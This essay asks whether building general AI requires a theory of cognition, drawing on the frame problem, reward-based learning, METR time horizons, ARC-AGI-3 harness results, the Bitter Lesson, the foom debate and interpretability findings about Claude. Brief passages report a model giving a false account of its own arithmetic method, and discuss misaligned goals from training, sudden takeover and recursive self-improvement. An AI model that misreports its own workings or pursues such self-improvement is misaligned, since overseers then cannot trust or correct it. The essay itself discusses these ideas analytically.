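Deciding what is relevant to a problem is itself a problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes first described a narrow version, the *frame problem*, in 1969. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, a program has rules that painting an object changes its colour and moving it changes its position. It paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden. The program can't conclude that the object is still blue, because its rules don't exclude the possibility that moving an object also changes its colour.

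The programmers can add a rule that moving things doesn't change their colour, but they need such a rule for almost every pair of action and property. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 rules. They would like to write a single rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Classical logic makes this difficult because adding a fact never cancels an earlier conclusion, so a rule can't have exceptions that nobody has listed yet.

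Researchers developed logics that allow such exceptions, but soon found a new problem. In 1987, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described a case in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. The logic allowed the obvious conclusion that he dies, but it also allowed that the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait and he lived, since each story contains one exception to the rule that things stay as they are. Later methods dealt with such cases, and the encyclopedia considers the technical problem more or less solved.

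The American philosopher Jerry Fodor saw a deeper problem, which is how a robot can tell which of its beliefs to reconsider when it acts. When a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard, it has to change its belief about where the cup is. If a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too, but the teapot has not. The robot can't check all its beliefs every time it moves, and it can't restrict itself to a fixed list, because what is relevant depends on what it is doing. It matters that the cup is ready to fill if the robot is making tea, and that the shelf under the cup is clear if it is cleaning the cupboard.

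Fodor argued that anything a mind knows could turn out to be relevant to anything else, as in science, where evidence for a theory can come from an unexpected field. He called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", and regarded it as a fundamental barrier to explaining thought as computation. Fast search doesn't solve this problem. A search engine can take a fraction of a second to find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but someone first has to think of searching for that combination.

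### Replies to Fodor

Engineers mostly used what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, in which a program updates what it expects to change and leaves the rest alone. Such a program will sometimes miss a relevant change it didn't expect. A defender can say that people do too, so a theory of human-level thought needn't explain how to consider everything relevant. Fodor accepted that people have limits but replied that this doesn't explain how they decide what to consider, which they usually do well.

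Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, asked the more manageable question of how a mind can have better than arbitrary expectations of relevance when it can't know in advance what will prove relevant. In their wider theory, information is more relevant the more it changes what someone believes and the less effort it takes to process. A mind could then start with whatever is easy to access and has usually been informative, and stop when the results are no longer worth the effort.

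Yudkowsky gave a similar answer, although he did not direct it at Fodor. He pointed out that evolution began with a few processes that sometimes suggested useful thoughts and then added more, rather than starting with every possible thought and narrowing them down. An early AI could likewise miss many thoughts that are obvious to people, as long as the thoughts it did have were good enough for general reasoning. This answers the claim that the problem is insoluble, but he left most of these processes for others to specify.

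Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, blamed the difficulty of deciding what is relevant on the assumption that a mind stores the world as a list of facts. If a program needs rules to decide what is relevant in a context, it needs further rules to recognise the context, and so on without end. He thought people avoid this regress because they are already familiar with how things around them behave. That may well be true, but it does not explain how familiarity lets them pick out what is relevant. In 2005, Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars proposed more of a mechanism, in which many specialised processes work in parallel. Each process checks whether it has something to contribute, and the successful contributions become available to all the others.

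LLMs complicate Fodor's argument because their attention mechanism, which learns in training what counts as a match, often finds what is relevant. Fodor was right that nobody could write down the rules of relevance, but builders have made fairly good progress without doing so. Their progress counts against the knowledge claim, that builders need a theory of cognition first, but it largely doesn't provide the explanation Fodor demanded.

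### Could reward produce everything else?

In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its abilities all serve the maximisation of reward. To keep itself well fed, for example, a squirrel must recognise nuts, remember where it buried them, plan for winter and deal with rivals. They argued that an agent that learns by trial and error to get as much reward as possible, in a rich enough world, should therefore develop the abilities it needs without anyone having a separate theory of each.

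This would refute the knowledge claim, but it gives some support to the component claim, which is that a general intelligence needs functions such as memory. The squirrel develops a memory because it would eat less without one.

The best example at the time was DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with a reward that depended only on the result. It discovered many strategies that people had taken centuries to develop. But its designers supplied the rules of each game and the tree search it used to plan, so reward alone was not quite enough even there.

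Learning from reward can also be impractically slow. If only one of the 10^13 plans above earns a reward, an agent that acts at random will succeed about once in 10^13 attempts, and until then it has nothing to learn from. Silver and colleagues offered no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. Real squirrels start with brains that evolution has been shaping for hundreds of millions of years.

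Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in "Scalar reward is not enough" (2022) that a single number can't properly represent several aims at once. Suppose a robot can clean a room in three ways. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 and 4. If the reward is a weighted average of the two scores, no choice of weights makes the third way best, because it always gets 4 and one of the others always gets at least 5. Yet the owner may reasonably prefer the third. Silver and colleagues could answer that the reward should be the lower of the two scores, which is still a single number and makes the third way best. That seems a good answer in this case, but it requires the designer to know exactly what the owner wants.

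An agent may not adopt even a well-chosen reward as its goal. Alex Turner argued in "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022) that reward strengthens whatever processes led to it, and that an agent need not end up wanting reward itself. Yudkowsky makes the same point about evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people whose desires are different enough that they use contraception.

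Developers now usually avoid the slow start by training an LLM on text first and then rewarding it for completing tasks. The LLM can already produce sensible plans before it earns its first reward, so the results are better evidence of what the two kinds of training can achieve together than of what reward can achieve alone.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

One widely used measure of these agents comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, observed that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out individual steps. It therefore measures tasks, mostly in software, by how long skilled people take to complete them. According to METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it should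 succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes people two hours much faster than they do.

A simplified model, which is not METR's, shows why length matters. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work. Its chance of avoiding a fatal mistake in each hour's worth is then about 94.4%, because 0.944^12 is about 0.5. Its chance of completing a 40-hour task is only about 10%, and its 80% horizon is just under four hours. Small gains in reliability, or in the ability to notice and repair mistakes, would make these horizons much longer.

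In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 failed half the time on tasks twelve hours long, up from about five hours for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, did not take the new figure literally, although she works at METR. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Such estimates require plenty of tasks that the model fails, and METR had already said in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that it had relatively few of these left. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

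The scale has problems for shorter tasks too. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time people need makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and re-analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes turned out to be nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Increasing an AI's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

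The overall trend is more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on the judgment tasks. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful, and the models were also worse than people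 at scoring philosophical arguments.

This is roughly what one would expect from training on reward, which works best when a computer can check the answer. It also fits Naam's complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks AI can complete. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% by October.

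### Games without instructions

METR's agents are given their goals. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs AI competitions, designed a test in which the agent has to work out the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of simple games, each with at least six levels, played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Nobody tells the player the rules or how to win. The foundation wanted to test how well an agent explores, models how the game works, identifies a goal, and plans. Together, these abilities cover most of the range from Yudkowsky's predictive grade to his manipulative one.

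Random search doesn't help. In a game that allows every type of move, a player can press one of five keys, undo the last move or click on any of 4,096 squares. That gives 4,102 choices for each move and more than 10^36 sequences of ten moves. The designers checked that a program moving at random for up to a million steps could not complete any level after the first. The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people who completed the same level, so an agent can't do well by trying everything.

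People could solve every game, while the best AI models scored below 1% in March 2026. By July, elaborate agents were doing much better. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes one that models each game as a program, guesses the goal and plans a way to reach it. If the plan doesn't complete the level, that is evidence against the model or the guess. This agent scored 78.4% on a community leaderboard.

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

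In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same private set of games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the difference came mainly from the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model, returns its moves and determines what it can remember. With the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The second harness used features OpenAI had designed for its models. It preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed the record when it grew too long, a process called compaction.

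In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the standard harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time from its past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old material, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score only 48% on these games, because wasted moves lower the score.

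Astra's two headline scores also came from different reasoning-effort settings, but this explains little of the gap. At the highest setting, it scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with OpenAI's. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with OpenAI's. Its score therefore depended far more on its memory than on how long it reasoned. The lower headline score is fairer for comparing companies' models, while the higher one is a better guide to what Astra can do when used as OpenAI intends. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness.

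These results support the claim that explaining a mind requires theories of its parts. Sol looked like a poor planner, and knowing that it was trying to win did not explain why it failed. OpenAI found the cause by examining what the model could remember.

The most interesting evidence on the component claim is in Astra's notes. Astra recorded where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next, in a compact notation it made up as it played. In OPINE-World, the agent builds an explicit model of the game because researchers designed it to. Astra apparently did much the same without anyone designing that step for these games, though OpenAI has not published enough about Astra's training to show how it learned this.

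With OpenAI's harness, Astra took fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize does not claim that this makes Astra an artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings. In Yudkowsky's terms, an agent that tries to answer the question "What wins this game?" already has the goal of winning. The gardener first had to decide that the seedlings were worth saving.

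## Did large trained models make a theory of cognition unnecessary?

If GPT-6 Astra learned to take useful notes without anyone designing the habit, that fits a pattern Rich Sutton described seven years earlier in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that the most effective methods were general ones that could use ever more computing power. Researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, and they found it satisfying, but progress then levelled off and simpler methods that used more computing power overtook their programs.

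Sutton thought the main reason was the falling price of computation. If computing power were fixed, expert knowledge would be almost the only way to improve a program. But if the amount a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in 20 years. A good chess program must examine roughly six times as many positions to look one move further ahead, counting each player's move separately, so a thousandfold increase lets it look nearly four moves further. In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson found that each extra move raised his chess program's rating by roughly 200 points, enough to score about 75% against the version that looked one move less far ahead.

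Sutton's first example was chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 mainly by searching very deeply, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Much the same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods that did more computation beat programs based on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract in the 1970s. Neural networks later used even more computation and even less built-in knowledge. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features replaced programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes.

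Sutton and Yudkowsky both thought that minds are complicated, but they drew opposite conclusions. Yudkowsky concluded that builders must understand the complexity. Sutton called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and concluded that builders should stop trying to put those contents in and should supply only methods that can discover such complexity. He thought search and learning were the most important of these methods.

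Richard Sutton's history of AI in "The Bitter Lesson" is slightly oversimplified. Deep Blue's chips recognised about 8,000 features of chess positions, which its designers had chosen and adjusted with help from grandmasters. Sutton also acknowledged that the successful vision networks still had some built-in structure. And in all four of his examples, it is easy to tell whether a program has done well, and search and learning are most likely to succeed on tasks like that.

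### Predicting a model without explaining it

LLMs are a much broader example, since the same training method produces a system that can translate, write programs and answer questions about law. In "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated how a model's average prediction error depends on N, the number of weights, and D, the number of tokens in its training text:

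error = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the two fractions are about 0.08 and 0.16, and the error is about 1.94. Doubling both weights and tokens reduces the error to about 1.89. The formula has no terms for memory, concepts or goals. OpenAI used a similar method to predict GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

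Such formulas let a company plan an expensive training run without knowing how the finished model will work. They don't predict what abilities an improvement from 1.94 to 1.89 will bring. OpenAI reported that some of GPT-4's abilities were still hard to predict, including one that had declined as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Dario Amodei wrote in "The Urgency of Interpretability" (2025) that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it chooses one word over another.

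### A few insights or thousands?

In 2008, well before LLMs, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in blog posts about how much the builder of a general intelligence would have to discover. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects these posts, which are mostly about whether one AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world.

Hanson imagined a company that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to this. Engelbart understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But the team never became radically more productive than others, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that even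 visiting the future to see modern software would have helped much. He wrote that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson thought that most of what makes a mind capable is its content, the great number of particular things it knows, which is why he admired Cyc's attempt to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Yudkowsky gave more weight to what they called architecture, the basic design of the mind. Chimpanzees and people have fairly similar brains, yet only people build cities, which suggested to him that a modest change in design can matter enormously. Hanson replied that the change might have been a single gain that allowed people to accumulate culture. In a 2008 post, he imagined 20 insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness. Together they would improve it about a millionfold, and he thought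 even that would fall far short of what a sudden takeover required.

In 2002, Yudkowsky insisted on a complex set of principles. He seems to have changed sides since then, but he could consistently hold both that a mind has many parts and that a single team could discover how to build them. Hanson disagreed with him about how many discoveries builders need and how widely the work must be shared, and the number of parts in a mind doesn't settle either question.

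Yudkowsky had hardly changed his mind about the knowledge claim by 2008. In his post "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", he recalled a conversation with someone who admired neural networks because they solve problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky replied that not knowing how an AI works is a disadvantage, since the ignorance can't be what makes it succeed. He added that even if someone could build an AI this way, there would be no reason to expect it to behave well. These are two different objections, that the method won't work and that it will be dangerous if it does, and only the first defends the knowledge claim.

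### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that had learned without any human games. Its neural network started with random weights. For each position, the network gives a probability for every move and estimates who will win. The program then uses the network to guide a search through 1,600 continuations, which usually finds better moves than the network does alone.

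Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 40%, but the search devotes 400 of its continuations to A and 1,200 to B because B keeps turning out well. Training then adjusts the network's probabilities towards 25% for A and 75% for B, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result. The improved network makes the next search better. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, the program won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

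Yudkowsky argued in "AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate" that AlphaGo Zero supported his side of the foom debate. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and DeepMind built a stronger program by discarding all of it. The design was also simpler than before, with one network instead of two.

Hanson replied in "What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?" that computer science has long had simple, general tools that outperform people. Programs can sort lists far better than anyone, and a standard statistical formula can make better predictions than experts from the same data. Together, such tools had not come close to general intelligence. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, but doubted that it was the last, or nearly the last, that builders would need.

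Hanson had the stronger argument at the time, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so success at it is little evidence of how many tools other problems require. LLMs have since made his position on architecture harder to defend, because variants of one design now handle a very wide range of work. But they support much of what he said about content, because LLMs, unlike AlphaGo Zero, are trained on as much human knowledge as companies can collect. Neither man had expected a simple design to absorb that content by predicting text, which made most of the manual work of Cyc's staff unnecessary.

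### How Yudkowsky came to see his own paper

Yudkowsky had abandoned the theory in "Levels of Organization" long before LLMs appeared. In a LessWrong comment some years after writing the paper, he said he had discarded the theory and that readers of his posts could have guessed this. The posts had moved towards probability theory and ideal decision-making. In 2008, for example, he proposed measuring how strongly a mind steers the world by asking what fraction of the possible outcomes are at least as good, by its own standards, as the one it achieved. If the fraction is 1 in 1,024, the mind has exerted 10 bits of what he called optimisation power. This measure applies to any agent and doesn't specify the parts of a mind, so it contributes to a general theory of intelligence rather than a theory of cognition.

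He gave up his particular list of parts, but he did not accept that builders could do without understanding. He was slow to expect much from trained networks. In a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had thought this technology would get.

By 2025, Yudkowsky was treating training as the normal way to make an AI. He and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, titled one chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "Grown, Not Crafted". They explain that engineers understand how training adjusts a model's weights but not the resulting mind, because nobody can tell from billions of numbers why the model talks as it does. They consider this a main source of danger, since people who can't explain an AI's behaviour also can't make sure that it wants what they intended.

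This contradicts the part of the 2002 programme in which a team works out every step of a thought before the machine has it. It also undermines Yudkowsky's dismissal of neural networks as generic but not general. He was right to distinguish the two, but a generic training method has produced systems far more general than he expected.

Training even avoids a danger he had warned designers about, which was that they would simplify the human mind and leave out something important. For instance, he cited evidence from brain damage that the machinery for recognizing faces also helps people acquire other kinds of fine visual expertise, such as telling apart very similar objects. A designer who left out face recognition as a human speciality that an early AI didn't need might lose those abilities too. Training doesn't require a designer to guess which parts matter, because it tends to keep whatever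 reduces the error, even if nobody has noticed what it does.

The book neither supports nor undermines the component claim, because a mind that people grow may have as many parts as one they design. Its case for danger depends heavily on the explanation claim. Much of that case would fail if engineers could predict a model's goals from how they trained it, without understanding its parts.

### The structure that designers still choose

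Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of deep learning, denied that AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero had learned from nothing. In "Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence" (2018), he described a mind's abilities as a function of its experience and its built-in procedures, ways of representing information, and knowledge. DeepMind had removed most of the built-in knowledge but kept the games' rules, the search procedure and a network design suited to patterns on a board.

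DeepMind measured how much search contributed to AlphaGo Zero's strength. The complete system had a rating of 5,185, and its network without search had 3,055. That gap implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the complete system. Marcus proposed that a more general AI would need about ten built-in things, including ways to represent objects, places and causes.

Some of the built-in structure later proved replaceable. In 2019, DeepMind's MuZero matched AlphaZero's results while learning its own model of each game, although it still used search. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network that played online blitz chess at grandmaster level without searching. But it had learned from about 15 billion evaluations by Stockfish, a chess program that does search, so its training data still depended on search.

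The same thing happened to the structure Sutton had allowed in vision. Most vision networks had used *convolution*, which applies the same small detector at every point of an image, so the network detects a cat in the corner the same way as a cat in the middle. In "An Image is Worth 16x16 Words" (2020), Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut images into patches and gave them to a transformer, the type of network used in LLMs. The transformer did worse than the best convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but slightly better when trained on 300 million. Built-in structure therefore partly substitutes for data, and matters most when data are scarce.

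Some structures are harder to replace. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size summary of what it has read. LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as transformers did, but they stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens, while transformers kept improving as they had more earlier text to use. Designers also supply tools, memory stores and harnesses, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much these can matter.

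So Marcus was right that builders choose structure, and the choice can be decisive, but making it doesn't require a theory of cognition. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention in 2014 because a translation network was losing information from the start of long sentences. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues added connections that let information skip layers because very deep image networks were hard to train. Each team knew what its component was for, as Newcomen knew what his piston was for, but neither worked from an account of the mind.

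### Borrowed cognition

Another reply is that the theory came in through the training data, which contains the categories, arguments, plans and corrections of the people who wrote it. A model that learns to predict a mathematical proof, for example, is learning from the result of a mathematician's reasoning. Similarly, a sculptor who knows no anatomy can make an accurate plaster cast of a face, but needs an existing face to cast.

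LLMs learn from text written by intelligent people, which is a good explanation of why training works so well. This weakens one argument from LLMs, because their success doesn't show that builders could have produced general ability in a world without such writers. But it does little to support the claim that builders need a theory of cognition, since the builders of LLMs still don't have one.

Sutton has used the same fact against LLMs. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that they use enormous amounts of computing power, but he thought they also build in a great deal of human knowledge, which his essay had warned against. He said that LLMs learn what a person would say, not what will happen in the world, and have no real goal against which to judge how well they have done. He expected systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake them, as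 search overtook chess programs built on human expertise.

Sutton's complaint applies most strongly to models trained only on text. Developers now also reward models for completing tasks, which gives them something like a goal, though the models still don't usually learn from experience once they are in use. Even if he is right about LLMs, his criticism doesn't support the knowledge claim, because he wants builders to supply less knowledge of the mind's contents. He does accept some division into parts. "The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker" (2022) proposes four: one that perceives, one that chooses actions, one that estimates future reward and one that predicts what actions will lead to.

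### Parts that training built

A better test of the component claim is whether training creates parts that designers did not specify. In "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022), Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described a simple example. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Pettigrew" and later reaches "Mrs" again. One attention unit has already marked "Pettigrew" as the word that came after "Mrs". A second unit, in a later layer, finds the word with that mark and makes the model more likely to write "Pettigrew" next.

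This pair of units forms quite suddenly early in training, and at the same time the model becomes much better at using earlier text. Ordinary models with only one layer of attention don't develop the pair, because the second unit depends on the first one's output. The designers supplied attention and more than one layer, and training built a small memory system from them.

Training can also produce a method that the model misdescribes. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates that the total is roughly in the low nineties, while another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the textbook method of carrying the one.

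### A workspace in Claude

These mechanisms are small, but in July 2026 Anthropic reported something closer to a part of the mind. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tested for a structure from *global workspace theory*. Bernard Baars proposed this theory in 1988, and his and Shanahan's answer to the problem of relevance is based on it. According to the theory, the brain's specialised, mostly unconscious processes share a workspace, which only a small amount of information enters at a time. People can talk about this information, keep it in mind and reason with it.

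The researchers first looked for ideas that the model was ready to put into words. They measured how slightly changing each number in each layer's activity would affect the model's output at that point and later in the text. They named the method the *Jacobian lens*, because a table of such effects is called a Jacobian. They averaged the tables over 1,000 texts to remove effects peculiar to one context. For example, if raising a number makes "spider" more likely by 3 in one text and less likely by 3 in another, the average is zero and the method doesn't associate the number with "spider", whereas if it makes the word more likely by 2 in both, the average is 2.

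The result is a direction for every token in the vocabulary. By comparing the model's current activity with these directions, the researchers get a list of the words the model is most disposed to output at some point, even if not immediately. On average about 25 directions are noticeably active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

The researchers had chosen these directions only because they were connected with speech, but the model also used them to reason. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such replacements produced the matching answer 70% of the time. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4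 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers.

Replacing the hidden step ("ant") works best in earlier layers than replacing the answer ("6") does. We would expect this if the model first computes the animal and then its number of legs, and it suggests that the "ant" direction doesn't simply contain a bit of "6".

The team also used a separate method to find the model's full representation of each hidden step, then split it into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part was only about 10–15% of the whole, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped it from affecting the lens directions.

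Other tasks didn't depend on these directions. The team gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for the passage's language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered "Victor Hugo". But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model can also break lines at the right width without the character count appearing in the lens. The count does appear when someone asks for it, and changing it then changes the answer.

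Claude lost its more complex abilities when the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token across a range of layers. In the most severe version, its score on two-step questions fell almost to zero, though it could still identify the mood of a sentence. It did better on math problems when it could write out the steps, presumably because it could store results on the page instead.

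Nobody designed the model to have a workspace, but the team found one already present in a version trained only to predict text. This is the best evidence so far that training can produce a general-purpose part without anyone designing it.

### How much of a workspace is it?

The lens can identify only ideas named by a single token, so "prompt injection" (hiding commands in text that a model reads) shows up as two separate words. It lists the active ideas without showing how they fit together, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" could produce the same list. Some of its readings make no sense. The researchers also don't know what causes an idea to enter the workspace, which is the question a theory of cognition would most need to answer.

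Replacement ideas also carried over to different tasks less reliably than the best examples suggest. The researchers swapped the directions that represent countries, months, animals and numbers, and asked several kinds of question about each. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Countries worked best and numbers worst, possibly because the model represents small numbers differently.

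Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed the theory's account of the brain. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), they were impressed that the structure had emerged from training, and suggested that brains and machines may converge on a workspace as a solution. But they thought the paper had not fully demonstrated *ignition*, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. In later tests, the team gave the model a blend of two country names. The early layers reflected the mixture, but from about 38% of the way through the network the activity settled on one country or the other, which looks more like ignition.

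In the same set of commentaries, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues distinguished a collection of ideas that the model can report and use in reasoning, a single connected stream of such ideas, and the full workspace described by the theory, which also links specialised modules. They found strong evidence for the first. They were not convinced of the second, because different mechanisms might make different ideas available. The lens is also likely to pick out influential directions, since it finds them by their effects on later output.

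Neel Nanda, who leads research at Google DeepMind on how language models work, reported in his commentary that he had reproduced the core findings in Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from Alibaba. He took no strong position on the comparison with the brain. He had already expected something like a working memory, because a network that computes in steps has to store its intermediate results somewhere, and a standard format would let many later processes use them.

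Nanda's reasoning gives grounds to qualify the claim that nobody designed the workspace. In a transformer, every layer reads from and adds to one shared list of numbers, an arrangement that comes from the connections He and colleagues introduced for training deep networks. The architecture therefore supplied a shared channel, and training determined how the model used it. A workspace is less surprising in such a network than in one made of isolated modules, but the designers still did not plan the resulting division of labour.

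### What remains of the three claims

The claim that building a general intelligence requires a theory of cognition is now much weaker. Builders have produced systems that can plan, program and reason across many subjects, and they learned how those systems work mostly afterwards, if at all. One can still defend the claim by denying that these systems are general intelligences, but the definition of general intelligence would have to exclude systems that can do a great deal that Yudkowsky's first "imbecilic" mind was not expected to do. It is more plausible that builders need a theory of cognition if they want to know in advance that an AI will have the goals they intend.

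The component claim has held up better. Training has repeatedly produced ways to remember, categorise and combine information, and perhaps a workspace, without engineers specifying them. This suggests that such functions are useful to any capable system, but it doesn't establish that they are necessary, because the models learned from human writing and might have picked up a human way of organising thought from it. A stronger test would be to look for the same structures in an equally general agent trained without human data, but no such agent exists. The evidence also doesn't favour Yudkowsky's particular list of parts, which he has since abandoned.

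The claim about explanation is the strongest of the three, but it needs to be qualified. A formula that doesn't describe a model's internal parts can predict its average error very well. But someone who knew only that formula, and that the model had learned to predict text, could not have foreseen that removing ten directions would destroy its answers to two-step questions and leave its judgments of mood intact. Even the researchers who discovered this can't yet predict which other tasks depend on the workspace.

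## Must an AI understand its own cognition to improve itself?

Claude can't come to understand its own cognition by describing it. When Anthropic's researchers asked an earlier version how it had added 36 and 59, it gave the textbook method, which it had not used. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to understand itself much better than this. In 2002 he defined one as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. He thought its capacity to improve would depend on how much of its own design it understood.

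### What a machine could change and a brain can't

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the claim that evolution can't make several changes together if each is harmful without the others. DNA specifies proteins in three-letter units called codons. There are 64 codons but only 20 standard amino acids, so most amino acids have several codons. Evolution could in principle reassign a spare codon to a new amino acid and so make new kinds of protein. But many genes already use that codon, and reassigning it would spoil a vast number of proteins unless all those genes changed too. The claim is slightly too strong, since some yeasts have reassigned a codon, but such cases are rare. A programmer, by contrast, can change a definition and everything that depends on it in an afternoon.

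Deliberation evolved last, so he thought the older parts of the brain were poorly adapted to it. People can think about their thoughts, but they can't watch themselves form a concept or store a memory, let alone adjust a neuron. An AI might be able to do all of this. It might also move computing power from one mental process to another, or write a small program and use it as part of its thinking, as if Garry Kasparov could add a search program to his intuitive sense of a chessboard.

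An AI could also get more hardware. By Yudkowsky's figures, our ancestors' prefrontal capacity grew sixfold in five million years. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, it grows sixfold in 3.9 years. He granted that intelligence depends more on software than on hardware. He also thought AIs might share memories and skills directly, or pool their hardware into one larger mind. One person can do far more than six chimpanzees, so a single large mind might be better than a team of small ones.

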